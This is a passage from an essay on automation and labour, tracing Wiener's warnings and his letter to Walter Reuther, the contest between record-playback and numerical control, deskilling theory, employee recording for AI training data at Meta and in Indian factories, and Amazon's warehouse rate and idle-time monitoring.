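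Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of U.S. Steel, made a similar point with real figures. According to Time's *Automation*, he called fears of automation "just plain silly". He said that between 1940 and 1950 the number of American telephone operators rose by 79 per cent despite the spread of dial phones, and the number of accountants rose by 71 per cent despite electronic business machines. Accountancy kept growing, but telephone operators have since almost disappeared. If a job grows while machines do part of it, that is therefore poor evidence that it will survive when they take over the rest.

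The hot dog example has a similar limit, because it assumes that people can make buns more cheaply than a machine can. If machines become cheaper at that and at nearly everything else an ordinary person could learn, people may still find work, but possibly at a wage they cannot live on. One reader replied to the essay that horses were once productive members of the workforce. Wiener's bleakest claim, that people of ordinary ability would have nothing to sell, was about a time when the second industrial revolution was complete. The usual economic replies are strong against a forecast of mass unemployment while machines can do only some jobs, but much weaker against this claim.

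Wiener's more immediate worry was the speed of automation. He agreed that ending repetitive factory work might be good in the long run, but he expected a disastrous transition because each industrialist could take a quick profit and get out before the crash. An employer who replaces a hundred workers saves all their wages and loses only the small part of their spending that went on his own products. If every employer does the same, they may all run short of customers. Brown and Leaver had also noticed this problem, and insisted that their factories needed a large and reasonably solvent population of wage-earners.

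### The letter to Walter Reuther

According to Noble, Philip Alger of General Electric visited Wiener in the spring of 1949 to ask for advice on servomechanisms, devices that control movement by feedback, and invited him to give a talk. In May Edward Lynch, also of General Electric, asked him to lecture to the company's control engineers. Wiener refused both men, much as he had refused to send his wartime paper to the missile researcher. But the company could find other advisers, so he decided to warn the unions.

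Wiener first approached a union researcher he knew and then an official of the typographers' union, both without success. He told the official that automation would overtake the trade within a generation. Adamson notes that it did, and quotes Wiener's later complaint that the union official "comes too directly from the workbench" to think far ahead about his own craft.

On 13 August 1949 Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers (UAW). Noble reprints the letter in *Progress without People* (1995). Wiener said that a leading industrial corporation had asked him whether it should start making control mechanisms. He outlined the advice he could have given, which was to build a small, cheap, fast computer and connect it to instruments and moving shafts. He thought this would lead to factories without employees, including an automatic car assembly line. Under the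 existing industrial system, he wrote, the resulting unemployment "can only be disastrous". He expected a critical situation in ten to twenty years, or large-scale unemployment within two years if a war forced employers to replace the workers who went to fight.

Wiener told Reuther that he had turned the company down "unconditionally", and asked the union to form a policy. He offered to support either of two courses, without asking for payment. The union could "steal a march" on the corporations by taking part in producing the machines, with the profits going to an organisation that worked for the benefit of labour, or it could try to suppress the ideas completely. If Reuther was not interested, Wiener would probably have to look for a company with a liberal and honest labour policy, though he knew of none that was both trustworthy and strong enough to keep control of the results.

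Wiener could hardly have suppressed the ideas. *Fortune* had described the automatic factory three years earlier, he had published *Cybernetics*, and he warned in his letter that the ideas were "very much in the air". His silence might have delayed General Electric by a few months.

Ownership was a better idea because it addressed the weak point in the slave-labour argument. If machines are like slaves, what happens to displaced workers depends largely on who receives the income the machines produce. But a union would have needed a great deal of money to compete with General Electric, and it would have earned its profits by selling equipment that put its own members out of work. That conflict might have been tolerable if the profits had gone into a fund for those members. Wiener did not work out the details. Almost seventy years later, Portside's *Why Trade Unions Should Fund Automation*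 (2018) quoted his offer to argue for such investment.

Reuther answered by telegram four days after the date of the letter. He said he was "deeply interested", wanted to talk as soon as the union had finished its negotiations with the Ford Motor Company, and asked whether Wiener could come to Detroit. A folder of their correspondence at the Reuther Library runs from 1949 to 1952. In one letter from early in the Korean War, Wiener warned that some businessmen and military men saw preparation for war as a chance to get rid of the unions for good. A paper quoted in *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* concludes that Wiener's approaches to labour never led to the coordinated planning he knew would be necessary.

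The UAW accepted automation and bargained over its effects. In 1955 it won Ford's agreement to supplement laid-off workers' unemployment benefit. The Harvard Crimson's *Labor Convention* (1963) reported that most union leaders now thought a 35-hour week necessary. Reuther called the demand for a shorter week "a negative defense mechanism", which he said labour had to use because society was failing to deal with unemployment.

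Noble blames union leaders for sharing management's faith in technological progress, and argues that workers should have resisted the machines. He is right that unions have no say in the choice of equipment if they bargain only after the employer has chosen it. But Wiener had not offered Reuther a plan for changing that choice on the shop floor. He had proposed either suppressing public knowledge or founding a computer company, so Reuther had good reason to keep negotiating with Ford.

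### "The Machine Age" and the managers

Also in 1949, The New York Times invited Wiener to describe what "the ultimate machine age" would probably be. The Sunday editor, Lester Markel, disliked the first draft, so Wiener rewrote it. In August the paper asked him to send the first draft again so that it could combine the two. Wiener was travelling in Mexico and the draft was in his office at MIT, so he gave up on the essay. It stayed in MIT's archives until Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar, found it in December 2012. John Markoff then published long excerpts in The New York Times, and Beyond THC reposted his article.

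In *The Machine Age* (1949) Wiener wrote that, roughly speaking, a machine can do anything that people can do "in a clear and intelligible way". He was more cautious about economics than in his letter to Reuther, and said that nobody could tell without more experience when it would be better to use machines than people. In his most quoted warning, he predicted "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if society combined the new machines with the value that factories then placed on human beings.

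Wiener ended the essay by warning of a different danger, that machines will do what people ask them to do, not what people ought to ask. He recalled W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener saw a further risk in machines that learned, because the more independence people gave them, the more they could defy people's wishes.

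When the first edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* came out in August 1950, the Brooklyn Daily Eagle quoted Wiener as fearing a "decade or more of ruin and despair" (Afflictor reprints the report). In the 1954 edition, Wiener kept the slave-labour argument and still predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s look like a joke. But he added that he had since taken part in two big meetings with managers, had been delighted to find many of them aware of the social dangers, and no longer felt "as thoroughly pessimistic".

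One of these meetings was probably the Manhattan dinner of the Society for the Advancement of Management. According to Time, a vice president of Remington Rand told the guests that his company's UNIVAC computer could work out a complicated payroll for 10,000 employees in 40 minutes, and assured them that people accept new tools gradually. But Luther Gulick, president of the Institute of Public Administration, estimated that intelligent machines would replace about 7.5 million workers in ten years, and said that management and government had a duty to prepare.

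People had dismissed Wiener as an alarmist, so he understandably enjoyed the evening. But he had argued that competition for quick profits would drive employers to automate regardless of the long-term damage, and a manager's good intentions do not remove that pressure. His softer tone reflects a better opinion of managers, and he gave no new economic reason for it.

### Ten to twenty years

Counted from the date of the letter, Wiener's critical situation should have arrived between 1959 and 1969. The machines came more slowly than he expected. Programs began to control machine tools in those years, and computers began to control refineries and chemical works, but in 1969 many people still assembled cars by hand.

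Wiener was too quick to call the problem of sense organs "already effectively solved". A thermometer gives a computer one number, whereas a worker picking a bolt out of a full bin has to recognise it from any angle and judge how to grip it. Plants where liquids or sheets of metal flow past fixed instruments were therefore much easier to automate than the assembly line.

The mass unemployment did not come either. Between 1959 and 1969 the annual US unemployment rate stayed below 7 per cent and ended the decade at 3.5 per cent, compared with more than 20 per cent in the worst years of the 1930s. Union leaders remained worried. Time's *Labor Smash the Machines* found it strange that George Meany, president of the AFL-CIO, said automation was becoming "a curse to our society" when 70 million Americans had jobs.

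Critics mocked Wiener's forecast. *Automation*, an article in the journal *Left and Right*, called him an amateur social scientist and remarked that his predicted decade of ruin appeared to be at least 17 years late. This is slightly unfair, because Wiener had allowed up to twenty years for the tools to arrive, but the forecast was still wrong a few years later.

Automation did hurt particular groups. According to the paper quoted in *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, more than a million American factory workers lost their jobs in the first wave, including 160,000 members of the UAW. The paper dates the decline in the number of industrial workers from the 1960s, which is too early, since American manufacturing employment did not peak until 1979. But growth in total employment would have been little help to a laid-off 55-year-old machinist whose nearest new job was in another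 state.

The unemployment rate also excludes people who have stopped looking for work. A reader of the essay objected that the share of American men in the labour force had fallen from 87.5 per cent in 1950 to about 70 per cent. The author replied that more men were students, more lived into retirement, and more had working wives. These changes explain some of the fall but do not rule out automation as another cause. Even so, nothing in the figures resembles the catastrophe Wiener described to Reuther.

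### Displacement in 2025 and 2026

Wiener's forecast failed partly because the machines of his day could replace so little judgment. That is becoming less true of today's machines. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real paid freelance projects, and the best agent's work was judged at least as good as a human professional's on 2.5 per cent of them. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent on the index, while two other leading models scored about 21 per cent.

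A success rate of 41.3 per cent can already affect what a freelancer may charge. Suppose a client spends $60 to have an AI system attempt a project and to check the result, and hires a person if the attempt fails. Trying the AI first saves money on average if the person's fee is more than $60 divided by the success rate. That threshold is $2,400 at a success rate of 2.5 per cent, but only about $145 at 41.3 per cent. The client will still need a person for more than half of the projects, but many more freelancers now face competition from AI.

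Few of these effects show up so far in economy-wide figures. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off or dismiss more than a million people in an ordinary month. Goldman thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, the kind of new work that Wiener left out. However, a laid-off graphic designer is unlikely to get one of these jobs, and many of them will end when the buildings are finished.

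The count of layoffs could overstate or understate how many people AI has displaced. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because that sounds better than admitting to poor sales. A company that stops hiring junior staff displaces people without laying anyone off. HRD America's report on the November 2026 jobs figures put unemployment at 4.0 per cent but said that hiring had stalled. Wiener was wrong about the 1960s, and the United States does not have mass unemployment now. But his argument about what happens when machines can do most routine judgment more cheaply than people is only beginning to be properly tested.

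### The workers who stayed

Wiener wrote far more about workers who would lose their jobs than about closer control of those who kept them. His letter to Reuther was about unemployment, and the workers in his automatic factory are mostly people about to lose their jobs. In a passage that Adamson quotes, he did warn that the real danger of machines was that a group of people might use them "to increase their control over the rest of the human race", but he did not apply this to a foreman's control over workers on a shift.

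Reuther's members were more immediately concerned with how hard they had to work in the jobs they still had. In May 1949, three months before Wiener wrote, workers at Ford struck for more than three weeks over the speed of the assembly line.

Wiener's design for the automatic factory suggests why this problem would last. Sensors, computers and programs became cheap long before engineers could build a good substitute for the human hand. An employer who cannot replace the hand can still install the rest of the system around the worker. A photoelectric cell that counts sheets of paper can also count the parcels a worker packs, and the computer can send its correction to her instead of to a motor.

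## How workers' knowledge is moved into programs

A computer can send a packer a useful correction only if somebody has already worked out how the packing should be done. Employers usually get this knowledge by observing people who do the job well. They record the work, turn the record into a standard method, and give the method back to workers as instructions. Managers used stopwatches for this in the 1880s, and engineers used magnetic tape in the 1940s. Companies now use scanners, keystroke logs and cameras strapped to workers' heads.

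### Time and motion study

Taylor had trained as a machinist and knew that foremen often understood a job less well than the people doing it. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), he wanted managers to collect the knowledge that workers had built up over generations and reduce it to rules. He would pick several skilled workers, list their separate movements, time each one with a stopwatch and drop any that seemed useless. He then combined the quickest version of each remaining movement into a new method, which a planning department wrote out on an instruction card.

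Suppose a job has four movements whose best times are 4, 6, 3 and 7 seconds, or 20 seconds in total. If the manager adds a fifth for rest and delays, the standard time is 24 seconds, or 150 pieces an hour. If he adds half, it is 30 seconds, or 120 pieces an hour. Timing the movements cannot determine which allowance is fair, so time study transfers that judgment from the worker to the person doing the timing.

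Frank and Lillian Gilbreth cared more about workers' movements than about how long they took. Frank, a former bricklayer, cut the motions needed to lay a brick from 18 to about five. An adjustable scaffold spared the bricklayer from stooping. The bricklayer also no longer had to turn each brick over to find its best face, because a labourer sorted the bricks beforehand and stacked them the right way up. Taylor reported that output rose from 120 bricks an hour to 350. The changes were probably good for the bricklayer's back, but they also passed a little of his judgment to the lower-paid labourer. The Gilbreths later filmed workers beside a fast clock and broke their hand movements into elements such as searching, grasping and holding.

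Some of the knowledge on the cards was new. Taylor experimented on metal cutting for about 26 years and found that the best cutting speed depended on twelve variables, including the hardness of the metal and the depth of the cut. His colleagues then built slide rules that gave the best speed in under half a minute. No machinist had known how to calculate it, so this knowledge was not taken from machinists. But machinists could have used the slide rules to make better decisions themselves, and in Taylor's system the planning department normally decided for them. Workers could suggest improvements, which management would test and accept or refuse.

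An instruction card is already a kind of program, although a person carries it out, and Wiener saw time study as a forerunner of factory programming. He contrasted the mechanic's lathe with the screw machine, which makes screws in quantity almost unattended. The shape of a screw machine's metal cams fixes its sequence of cuts, so it suits long runs of the same part. A tape is much easier to change, so it could extend automatic control to parts that a factory makes only a few dozen at a time.

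Small batches were also where machinists used the most judgment. Wiener left the taping to a specialist and did not consider whether the mechanic could make the tape himself.

### Two ways to program a machine tool

By the time Wiener's book appeared, General Electric had built a system, **record-playback**, that let the mechanic do this. Noble tells its history. In 1946 Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, two young engineers at the company's works in Schenectady, New York, began looking for uses for devices developed during the war. Holmes had been inspired by *Machines Without Men*, the *Fortune* article on the automatic factory. The two demonstrated their system in 1947.

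In record-playback, a machinist makes the first part in the usual way while a magnetic tape records the movements of the machine. When someone plays the tape back, motors repeat the movements to cut another part. General Electric's system was accurate to about a thousandth of an inch, as good as comparable machines on the market. The engineers also planned to erase mistakes, cut out the pauses in which the machinist checked his blueprint, and play the tape faster than they had recorded it.

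The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed **numerical control** for the US Air Force. A programmer at a desk studies the blueprint, has to anticipate in detail each operation the machine will need to perform, and works out the tool's path in numbers. A punched tape carries these numbers to the machine. Someone then has to run the tape on a real machine to find the mistakes.

Noble compares numerical control to the Jacquard loom, whose punched cards specified a pattern thread by thread. He compares record-playback to the player pianos that reproduced a pianist's performance.

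| | Record-playback | Numerical control |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the program | A machinist, by making the first part | A programmer, from a blueprint |
| What the tape holds | Recorded movements | Calculated movements |
| Where the work happens | Shop floor | Usually an office |
| Hardest possible part | The hardest a machinist can make | The hardest a programmer can describe and the machine can cut |

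Record-playback threatened machinists' jobs too. Holmes's boss, Harry Palmer, described it as a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", which would allow a factory to hire cheaper operators for the rest of the work. The machinist who made the tape would still use his judgment and would become more important, but the colleague who would once have made the next fifty parts might only load and unload the machine.

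Neither system removed the need for judgment during production. Peaslee considered it an advantage that the tape captured even a machinist's unconscious adjustments for tool wear. But if the machinist moves a worn cutter in by an extra two thousandths of an inch during recording, a new cutter will cut two thousandths too deep when an operator plays back the tape. The machine's feedback will not correct this, because it compares the tool's position with the position on the tape, and the two agree. An operator can supply the missing feedback by measuring the part and stopping the machine. Noble criticises the designers of both systems for assuming that operators would have little to do.

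### Why numerical control won

Noble argues that managers' desire for control over machinists helped to decide the matter. General Electric had lost a bitter strike at Schenectady in 1946. When it brought in faster cutting tools, it had high-speed specialists run the lathes during time studies to set the standard output as high as possible. In August 1950, three hundred workers in the division where Holmes and Peaslee had built their system walked out over the pace of work.

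Engineers who had worked there told Noble that record-playback left too much power on the shop floor. Earl Troup recalled that under record-playback "the control of the machine remains with the machinist", who could decide speeds and output. According to Orrin Livingston, managers preferred numerical control because they could sit in their offices, write down what they wanted and hand it to somebody. In 1968 Erik Christenson, a consultant to the Trades Union Congress, surveyed the automatic systems in use in Britain. He found that machinists kept control of the process, and their old pay scale, only where they programmed the machines by recording or some other manual method.

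Noble's best evidence comes from Ford. Ralph Kuhn, a Ford supervisor, thought the company's computer-based programming was too slow and expensive for making dies, the shaped tools that stamp out car parts. He spent a few hours teaching two machinists a simpler way to write numerical control tapes with a calculator and a tape punch. On three typical parts, their tapes cost a fifth as much as the programming office's and took a quarter of the time. The tool and die shop used his method for a year and a half. Then the United Automobile Workers, the union Wiener had written to, asked that its members keep the programming work. Ford refused, and Kuhn had to give up the method.

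The company dropped a method it had already used for eighteen months just when the union claimed the work, and the doubts about this case do not explain that timing. The test was small, with two machinists and three parts, and the story comes from Kuhn, who was still angry about it years later. Ford's programmers had also spent a great deal on their own system and had reason to protect it.

The case against Noble is stronger at General Electric. Record-playback was unfinished, its 200-odd electronic tubes frightened manufacturers, and playback added its own errors to those from recording. The Air Force was beginning to want parts that required a machine to move along five axes at once. No machinist could make these by hand, so there was nothing to record. Palmer also remembered that the company stopped promoting record-playback after it accepted a multi-million-dollar order for numerical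 control, an ordinary commercial reason. Noble replies that machinists could already make more than 90 per cent of what the metalworking industry needed, and that numerical control also had serious technical problems but received the money to solve them.

Most of that money came from the Air Force. Jack Rosenberg, who designed a later numerical control system, recalled that by 1955 MIT's work had not persuaded a single aerospace company to risk its own funds on one. This is hard to reconcile with any explanation based mainly on managers' wish for control. If aircraft companies had badly wanted numerical control to use against machinists, at least one should have been willing to pay for it.

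Record-playback also succeeded in robotics. The first industrial robot, the Unimate, went to General Motors in 1961, and workers programmed it by guiding its arm through a task such as spot welding. General Motors did not favour union power, but it accepted shop-floor programming for tasks whose movements were very hard to calculate.

Noble blames a combination of military money, engineers' love of abstract methods and managers' desire for control. Air Force money probably explains why numerical control was available to companies at all. Managers' desire for control better explains why Ford kept machinists from writing the tapes once it had the machines.

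### Braverman's deskilling thesis

Ten years before Noble's book, Harry Braverman, an American Marxist and former coppersmith, had developed a general theory of such cases. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), he argued that employers under capitalism tend to separate the planning of work from its execution. In this process, called **deskilling**, knowledge moves from workers to managers and machines, and the jobs that remain need less skill and pay less.

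Braverman took the economic reason from Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century computing pioneer. Suppose a machinist earns $6 an hour and spends a quarter of his time planning and the rest on tasks that anyone could learn quickly. If the employer has a planner do the planning at $6 an hour and an operator do the other tasks at $3, an hour's work costs $3.75. The saving depends on the two working separately without mistakes or delays, and the example of the worn cutter gives some reason to doubt that they can.

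Critics mainly object that Braverman treated managers' plans as results. He deliberately left out what workers thought and how they organised. Michael Burawoy, a sociologist who took a job as a machine operator in the 1970s, found that his workmates made a game of beating their quotas, which drew them into cooperating with management. Other employers leave skilled workers some discretion because close control costs too much or makes people careless.

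Later evidence supports the critics on this point. In *From Taylorism to Algorithmic Management*, Rani and Williams compared the use of management software across six sectors in seven countries for the International Labour Organization. They trace much of this software to scientific management, as Braverman might have, but find that similar technologies have widely varying results in different workplaces, depending partly on the features managers choose and on institutions such as collective bargaining. Employers often have a good reason to try deskilling, but industrial development does not make it inevitable.

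Automation also creates skilled jobs such as programming, as some critics point out, and it may even raise the average level of skill. These gains do not help a machinist if a programmer in another building now makes the decisions the machinist used to make.

### German workers and digital manuals

Schaupp (2021), in *Cybernetic proletarianization*, shares much of Braverman's view but pays close attention to how workers responded. The title is his name for a process in which software helps make workers cheaper and easier to replace. Between 2017 and 2019 he studied four companies in Germany, to which he gave invented names. He worked on an assembly line at Smart Electrics, a mechanical engineering company, and as a bicycle courier for Smart Delivery, a food delivery company. At Smart Solutions, a chemical manufacturer, and Smart Shopping, an online retailer, he joined meetings at which workers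 discussed digital technology. He also interviewed 55 workers, engineers and managers, half of them at other companies, to check whether his findings held more widely.

At Smart Electrics, a screen at each workplace showed assembly instructions in words and pictures. The company had skilled assemblers write these instructions and told them to produce manuals that "any random person from the street" could follow. A manager said the aim was to speed up the work or give it to less qualified, cheaper people.

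To write a good manual, an assembler has to judge which order of steps works best, what a beginner is likely to get wrong, and which details a picture can leave out. For a few weeks, this work may have been more interesting than assembly. But the finished manual belonged to the company, which could use it without the person who wrote it. Taylor had needed managers with stopwatches to collect workers' knowledge, whereas Smart Electrics had workers record it themselves as part of their job.

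The other companies used software to shorten training or outsource work. Smart Delivery replaced personal training with a group video call, and a team leader said the company's principle was "to hire anyone". At Smart Shopping, workers followed instructions on a handheld scanner, and the company cut on-the-job training to a day and a half. Smart Solutions could give tasks to outside workers and still control how they did them.

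Simple instructions can help someone who would otherwise not get the job, but many of the new workers already had plenty of skill. Migrants made up as much as 70 per cent of the workforce in some of Smart Shopping's warehouses, according to workers there, and Schaupp found that most migrants in the companies he studied were highly overqualified for their jobs. One warehouse worker said, "I cannot make any decisions myself." Their situation is much closer to the wasted capacity Wiener complained about than to that of a beginner learning from a screen.

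The companies also reused the data to automate work. Smart Shopping automated part of its picking with transport robots, using records of how warehouse workers moved. In another case, managers tracked people driving vehicles around a factory, first to direct their work and then to develop an AI system that would replace them. Schaupp concludes that part of these workers' job is to make themselves superfluous.

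That conclusion fits the drivers better than the assemblers. Automation played only a minor role in the companies' plans, and a manager at Smart Electrics described cheap workers with digital instructions as an alternative to it. He said the company had automated so much because its employees were too expensive, and that he could now have some of the work done by hand. Moving knowledge into a program can therefore delay the use of robots, though it still weakens the bargaining position of the workers who had that knowledge.

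Workers resisted this. Some in the factories slowed down together or sabotaged equipment. Couriers logged out of the app in groups, and warehouse workers at Smart Shopping regularly went on strike, although their union was too weak to stop operations. In the factories, most workers who resisted were moved more by the insult to their dignity than by money. They said they were treated like robots, or like a dog. Schaupp notes that the trade unions hardly took up this complaint.

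His study shows how the process works but not how common it is, as he acknowledges. He inferred its stages partly by comparing companies at different points in the process. Smart Electrics had only just begun, and most of its assembly work was still highly skilled and reasonably secure. Its manuals are good evidence of what management wanted, but it was too early to say whether the assemblers would lose their jobs.

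### Recorded work as training data

In April 2026 Meta began installing software on its American employees' computers to record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional screenshots. According to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the company wanted to train AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Its models still performed poorly at tasks such as choosing from dropdown menus. A memo said that employees could help "simply by doing their daily work".

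Record-playback stored one person's work on a single part and repeated it. Meta hoped to collect examples from many people so that a model could learn general patterns and apply them to tasks nobody had recorded. This method doesn't require anyone to write down the standard procedure, so an employee whose clicks helped train a model has no document to check for mistakes, unlike an assembler with an instruction card.

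Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a future in which agents would do most of the work while employees directed and reviewed it. Wiener might have liked this, since machines would handle the dropdown menus while people kept the work that requires judgment. But Bosworth also wanted agents to learn from the moments when employees "felt the need to intervene". If a lawyer removes a risky clause from a contract drafted by an agent, the correction uses her judgment and also becomes an example that may make the next correction unnecessary. This is the higher grade of feedback that Wiener called learning.

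Meta was planning to lay off a tenth of its workforce, starting on 20 May. A tool that had been running for a month could hardly have trained replacements by then, but the timing helps explain why employees distrusted it. The company said it would not use the data to assess anyone's performance.

At first employees could not opt out. More than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme, according to *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026). They worried that it would capture passwords and immigration documents, and some feared it would help to replace them. In June Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Then an engineer found that people across the company could see the data, including private conversations. Meta suspended the programme, as *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026)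 reported on 22 June. In September it was still suspended, and Meta had not explained whether it had trained any model on the data. The company has indicated that taking part will be optional if the programme returns.

Training robots requires examples of physical work, and factories in India have become a source of them. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that thousands of factory workers there wear cameras that record their movements, and that AI companies buy the footage. Humaid's *EgoViz-120*, a dataset of similar recordings, contains 120 hours of footage from cameras worn on the heads and wrists of people mopping corridors, preparing food and doing laundry. It traces the positions of their hands and labels each action. The Gilbreths used a similar method, but to teach the movements to other people.

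A tailor wearing a camera may sew exactly as she did before, so the recording need not immediately reduce her room for judgment, but she has no say in how the record of her skill is used. The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026) describes a garment factory near Delhi where the personnel staff said the cameras would show clients the quality of the work and bring in orders and pay rises. The tailors suspected the real purpose was AI. Ankush Yadav and his friends prised the cameras open, put the memory cards into their phones and found recordings of their hands, their work and everything they had said.

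Some camera firms let factory owners monitor workers with the equipment in return for the footage, according to The Wire's *Told to train AI models, Indian workers fought back*. It cites an estimate that robotics laboratories may spend more than $1.5 billion over three years on between 100 million and one billion hours of footage of people using their hands, or roughly $1.50 to $15 an hour. GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation* reports that labour rights advocates doubt whether workers can meaningfully consent when nobody has told them what their data is worth or how companies will use it. The tailors near Delhi could not have bargained over a price, because they had to break open the cameras to learn what they were supplying.

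## Measuring and correcting workers in warehouses and on platforms

A hand-held scanner keeps a warehouse's stock records up to date. It also records the time of every scan, so the same data show how fast the worker is going. The cameras in the garment factory near Delhi recorded workers' skills for someone else to use later, whereas warehouse software can use a worker's record to correct her during the same shift, completing the feedback loop.

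*The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report from the US Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee, gives the most detailed account of this loop at Amazon. Staff working for the committee's chairman, Bernie Sanders, wrote it after conducting 135 interviews and receiving more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from workers. Amazon, which supplied 285 documents, calls the report selective and outdated. People who volunteer for such an inquiry have probably had worse experiences than most, so the interviews are a poor guide to how common each complaint is. The photographs of screens and the company's own letters are better evidence of how the system works.

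### What Amazon measures

Amazon measures how many tasks workers at computer workstations complete in an hour, which it calls their rate. Workers reported expected rates of up to 350 items an hour for putting stock away, 450 for picking items out, and 600 for sealing small packages in envelopes. At 600 an hour, a worker has six seconds for each envelope and seals 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour's break.

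Amazon also measures "takt time", the number of seconds between one scan and the next. One worker had to keep his average at 13 seconds or less over the whole shift, including time he spent stretching, using the toilet or dealing with a broken machine. At that pace, he would make about 2,490 scans in nine hours of work. If he loses half an hour to the toilet and another half-hour to a jammed machine, he has to fit the same number of scans into eight hours, or one every 11.6 seconds. The cause of a delay hardly mattered for Wiener's gun, because a motor supplied the extra push, but the warehouse worker has to make up the lost time himself, even when a machine caused the delay.

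The third measure is idle time. Software adds up the periods when a worker is logged off without a valid reason, or logged on but inactive. Amazon told the committee that it starts to count this as "unknown idle time" after 30 minutes in total, and as "time off task" after an hour. In 2020 it had described a stricter rule that counted any unplanned gap of five minutes or more between scans.

### Setting the pace

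A former packer near St. Louis gave the committee a card that listed the steps of her job and the seconds allowed for each. She had 37 seconds to fetch a box, tape it, collect and scan the order, add bubble wrap, close the box, label it and put it on the line. She was expected to pack 80 boxes an hour, which would take a little over 49 minutes at that pace, so the target included some slack. But the 37 seconds applied whether an order contained one item or thirty.

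Amazon has repeatedly denied that it has quotas, or at least "fixed quotas". In its reply to the Senate report, Amazon said that it bases expectations on what a site's team is achieving in a given week, adjusted for factors such as the season. The committee calls the denial a word game, and it is right on this point, because a target that changes from week to week is still a target.

According to a letter from Amazon's lawyers, the company compares each eligible worker's weekly performance with that of others doing the same work in the same building. It may discipline the slowest five per cent, and repeated discipline leads to dismissal. The rule covers entry-level workers in fulfilment centres, the warehouses that hold stock, once they have worked 160 hours there and at least five hours at the task that week. Amazon says these workers are a minority of its workforce and that it dismisses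 very few people this way.

### When the target is other people's output

A target of this kind behaves very differently from a fixed one. In an invented example, ten packers handle 80, 84, 88, 92, 96, 100, 104, 108, 112 and 116 parcels an hour. Their employer could decide whom to warn in several ways:

| Who gets a warning | At first | Everyone 10% faster | Everyone between 100 and 109 |
|---|---|---|---|
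| Anyone below 90 parcels an hour | 3 people | 1 person | Nobody |
| Anyone below 90% of the team's average | 3 people | 3 people | Nobody |
| The slowest fifth of the team | 2 people | 2 people | 2 people |

When everyone speeds up by 10 per cent, the second-slowest packer goes from 84 parcels an hour to about 92. She now passes the fixed target comfortably, but she is still in the slowest fifth, so she still gets a warning. In the last column, the packers are almost equally fast, and all of them work faster than the original average. Under the percentile rule, the two slowest still get warnings, at 100 and 101 parcels an hour.

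Under a percentile rule, a packer can escape a warning by speeding up, but only by pushing someone else into the slowest group. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating off when the room reaches 20. The percentile rule is more like a building where every thermostat leaves the heating on until its room is warmer than the coldest fifth of the rooms. There would always be a coldest fifth, so some heaters would always be on. As those rooms warmed up, they would overtake others, whose heaters would then come on, and the building would get hotter until the heaters reached their limit.

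In 2020, Amazon's rule applied to workers who were among the slowest five per cent and worked at half the expected rate or less. The committee could not establish whether the second condition still applies. If it does, a team in which nobody falls that far behind gets no warnings. But if the expected rate rises and falls with the team's output, a general speed-up also raises the minimum, as in the second row of the table.

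Amazon defends its expectations of workers as reasonable because it requires only what "the vast majority of them are showing us is doable". This is a fair answer to the charge that nobody can meet the targets, but it can't show that the pace is reasonable, because under a percentile rule most workers pass whatever the pace is.

Revising the target every week can also push the pace upwards. If everyone tries to be safe by working 2 per cent faster than last week's average, a team that starts at 100 parcels an hour will reach about 122 after ten weeks. The team could lower the target by slowing down together, but then each member could avoid a warning by working slightly faster than the others.

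A worker's rank also depends partly on luck. If chance alone decided who was in the slowest five per cent each week, a worker would have about a 49 per cent chance of being there at least once in 13 weeks. Slow workers tend to stay slow, so real warnings will be less evenly spread, but some will still go to people who had the heavy boxes that week.

### Messages, games and warnings

Much of the correction at Amazon happens without anyone giving an order. Some workstations show workers their actual and expected rates throughout the shift. One packer learned from a manager's message that she had averaged 262.54 boxes an hour since 6 a.m. and ranked 8th of 63. On Thursdays, "performance awareness kiosks" in some buildings show workers their percentile ranking for the week. Workers who see that they are behind can speed up before a supervisor needs to speak to them.

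Many workstations also have games in which people advance by working faster. Amazon says the games are voluntary and denies that they are intended to speed up work. But the software that some managers use to check on workers includes a claim that people who play see a 20 per cent rise in productivity over time, and a request to make sure the game screen is switched on. The games may not have caused that rise, since people who enjoy racing may be the ones who choose to play. Still, the claim is good evidence that managers hope the games will raise productivity. One worker told the committee that the games broke up the monotony but had also taken a serious toll on her body.

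Junior managers at several sites have to speak to the slowest workers on every shift. Their software prompts them to ask whether the worker knows her rate and takt time. One checklist includes whether she takes less than a second to read the screen and identify the number of items. The managers are in a loop too, because Amazon compares each building's output and cost per unit with daily goals and they have to explain any shortfall. One manager, whose software gave her no way to lower the goal, said she felt that she was forcing people to work harder and asked, "What if that person's having a bad day?"

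Idle time can lead to written warnings, then a final warning and dismissal. In December 2023 the system recorded 48 minutes of idle time for a worker at a warehouse of about a million square feet in Washington state. He said he had needed the toilet several times. His manager excused 14 minutes, which the warning describes as the time he took to walk there and back. The manager gave him a written warning for the other 34. Taylor's time-study men had to decide how much time to allow for rest and delay, and this manager made the same kind of decision after the fact. If he had excused a few more minutes, the total would have fallen below the 30 minutes at which Amazon starts counting.

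Some warnings arrive more than ten days after the event. By then a worker may not remember why she stopped, so some workers keep their own records in notebooks or time themselves with their watches.

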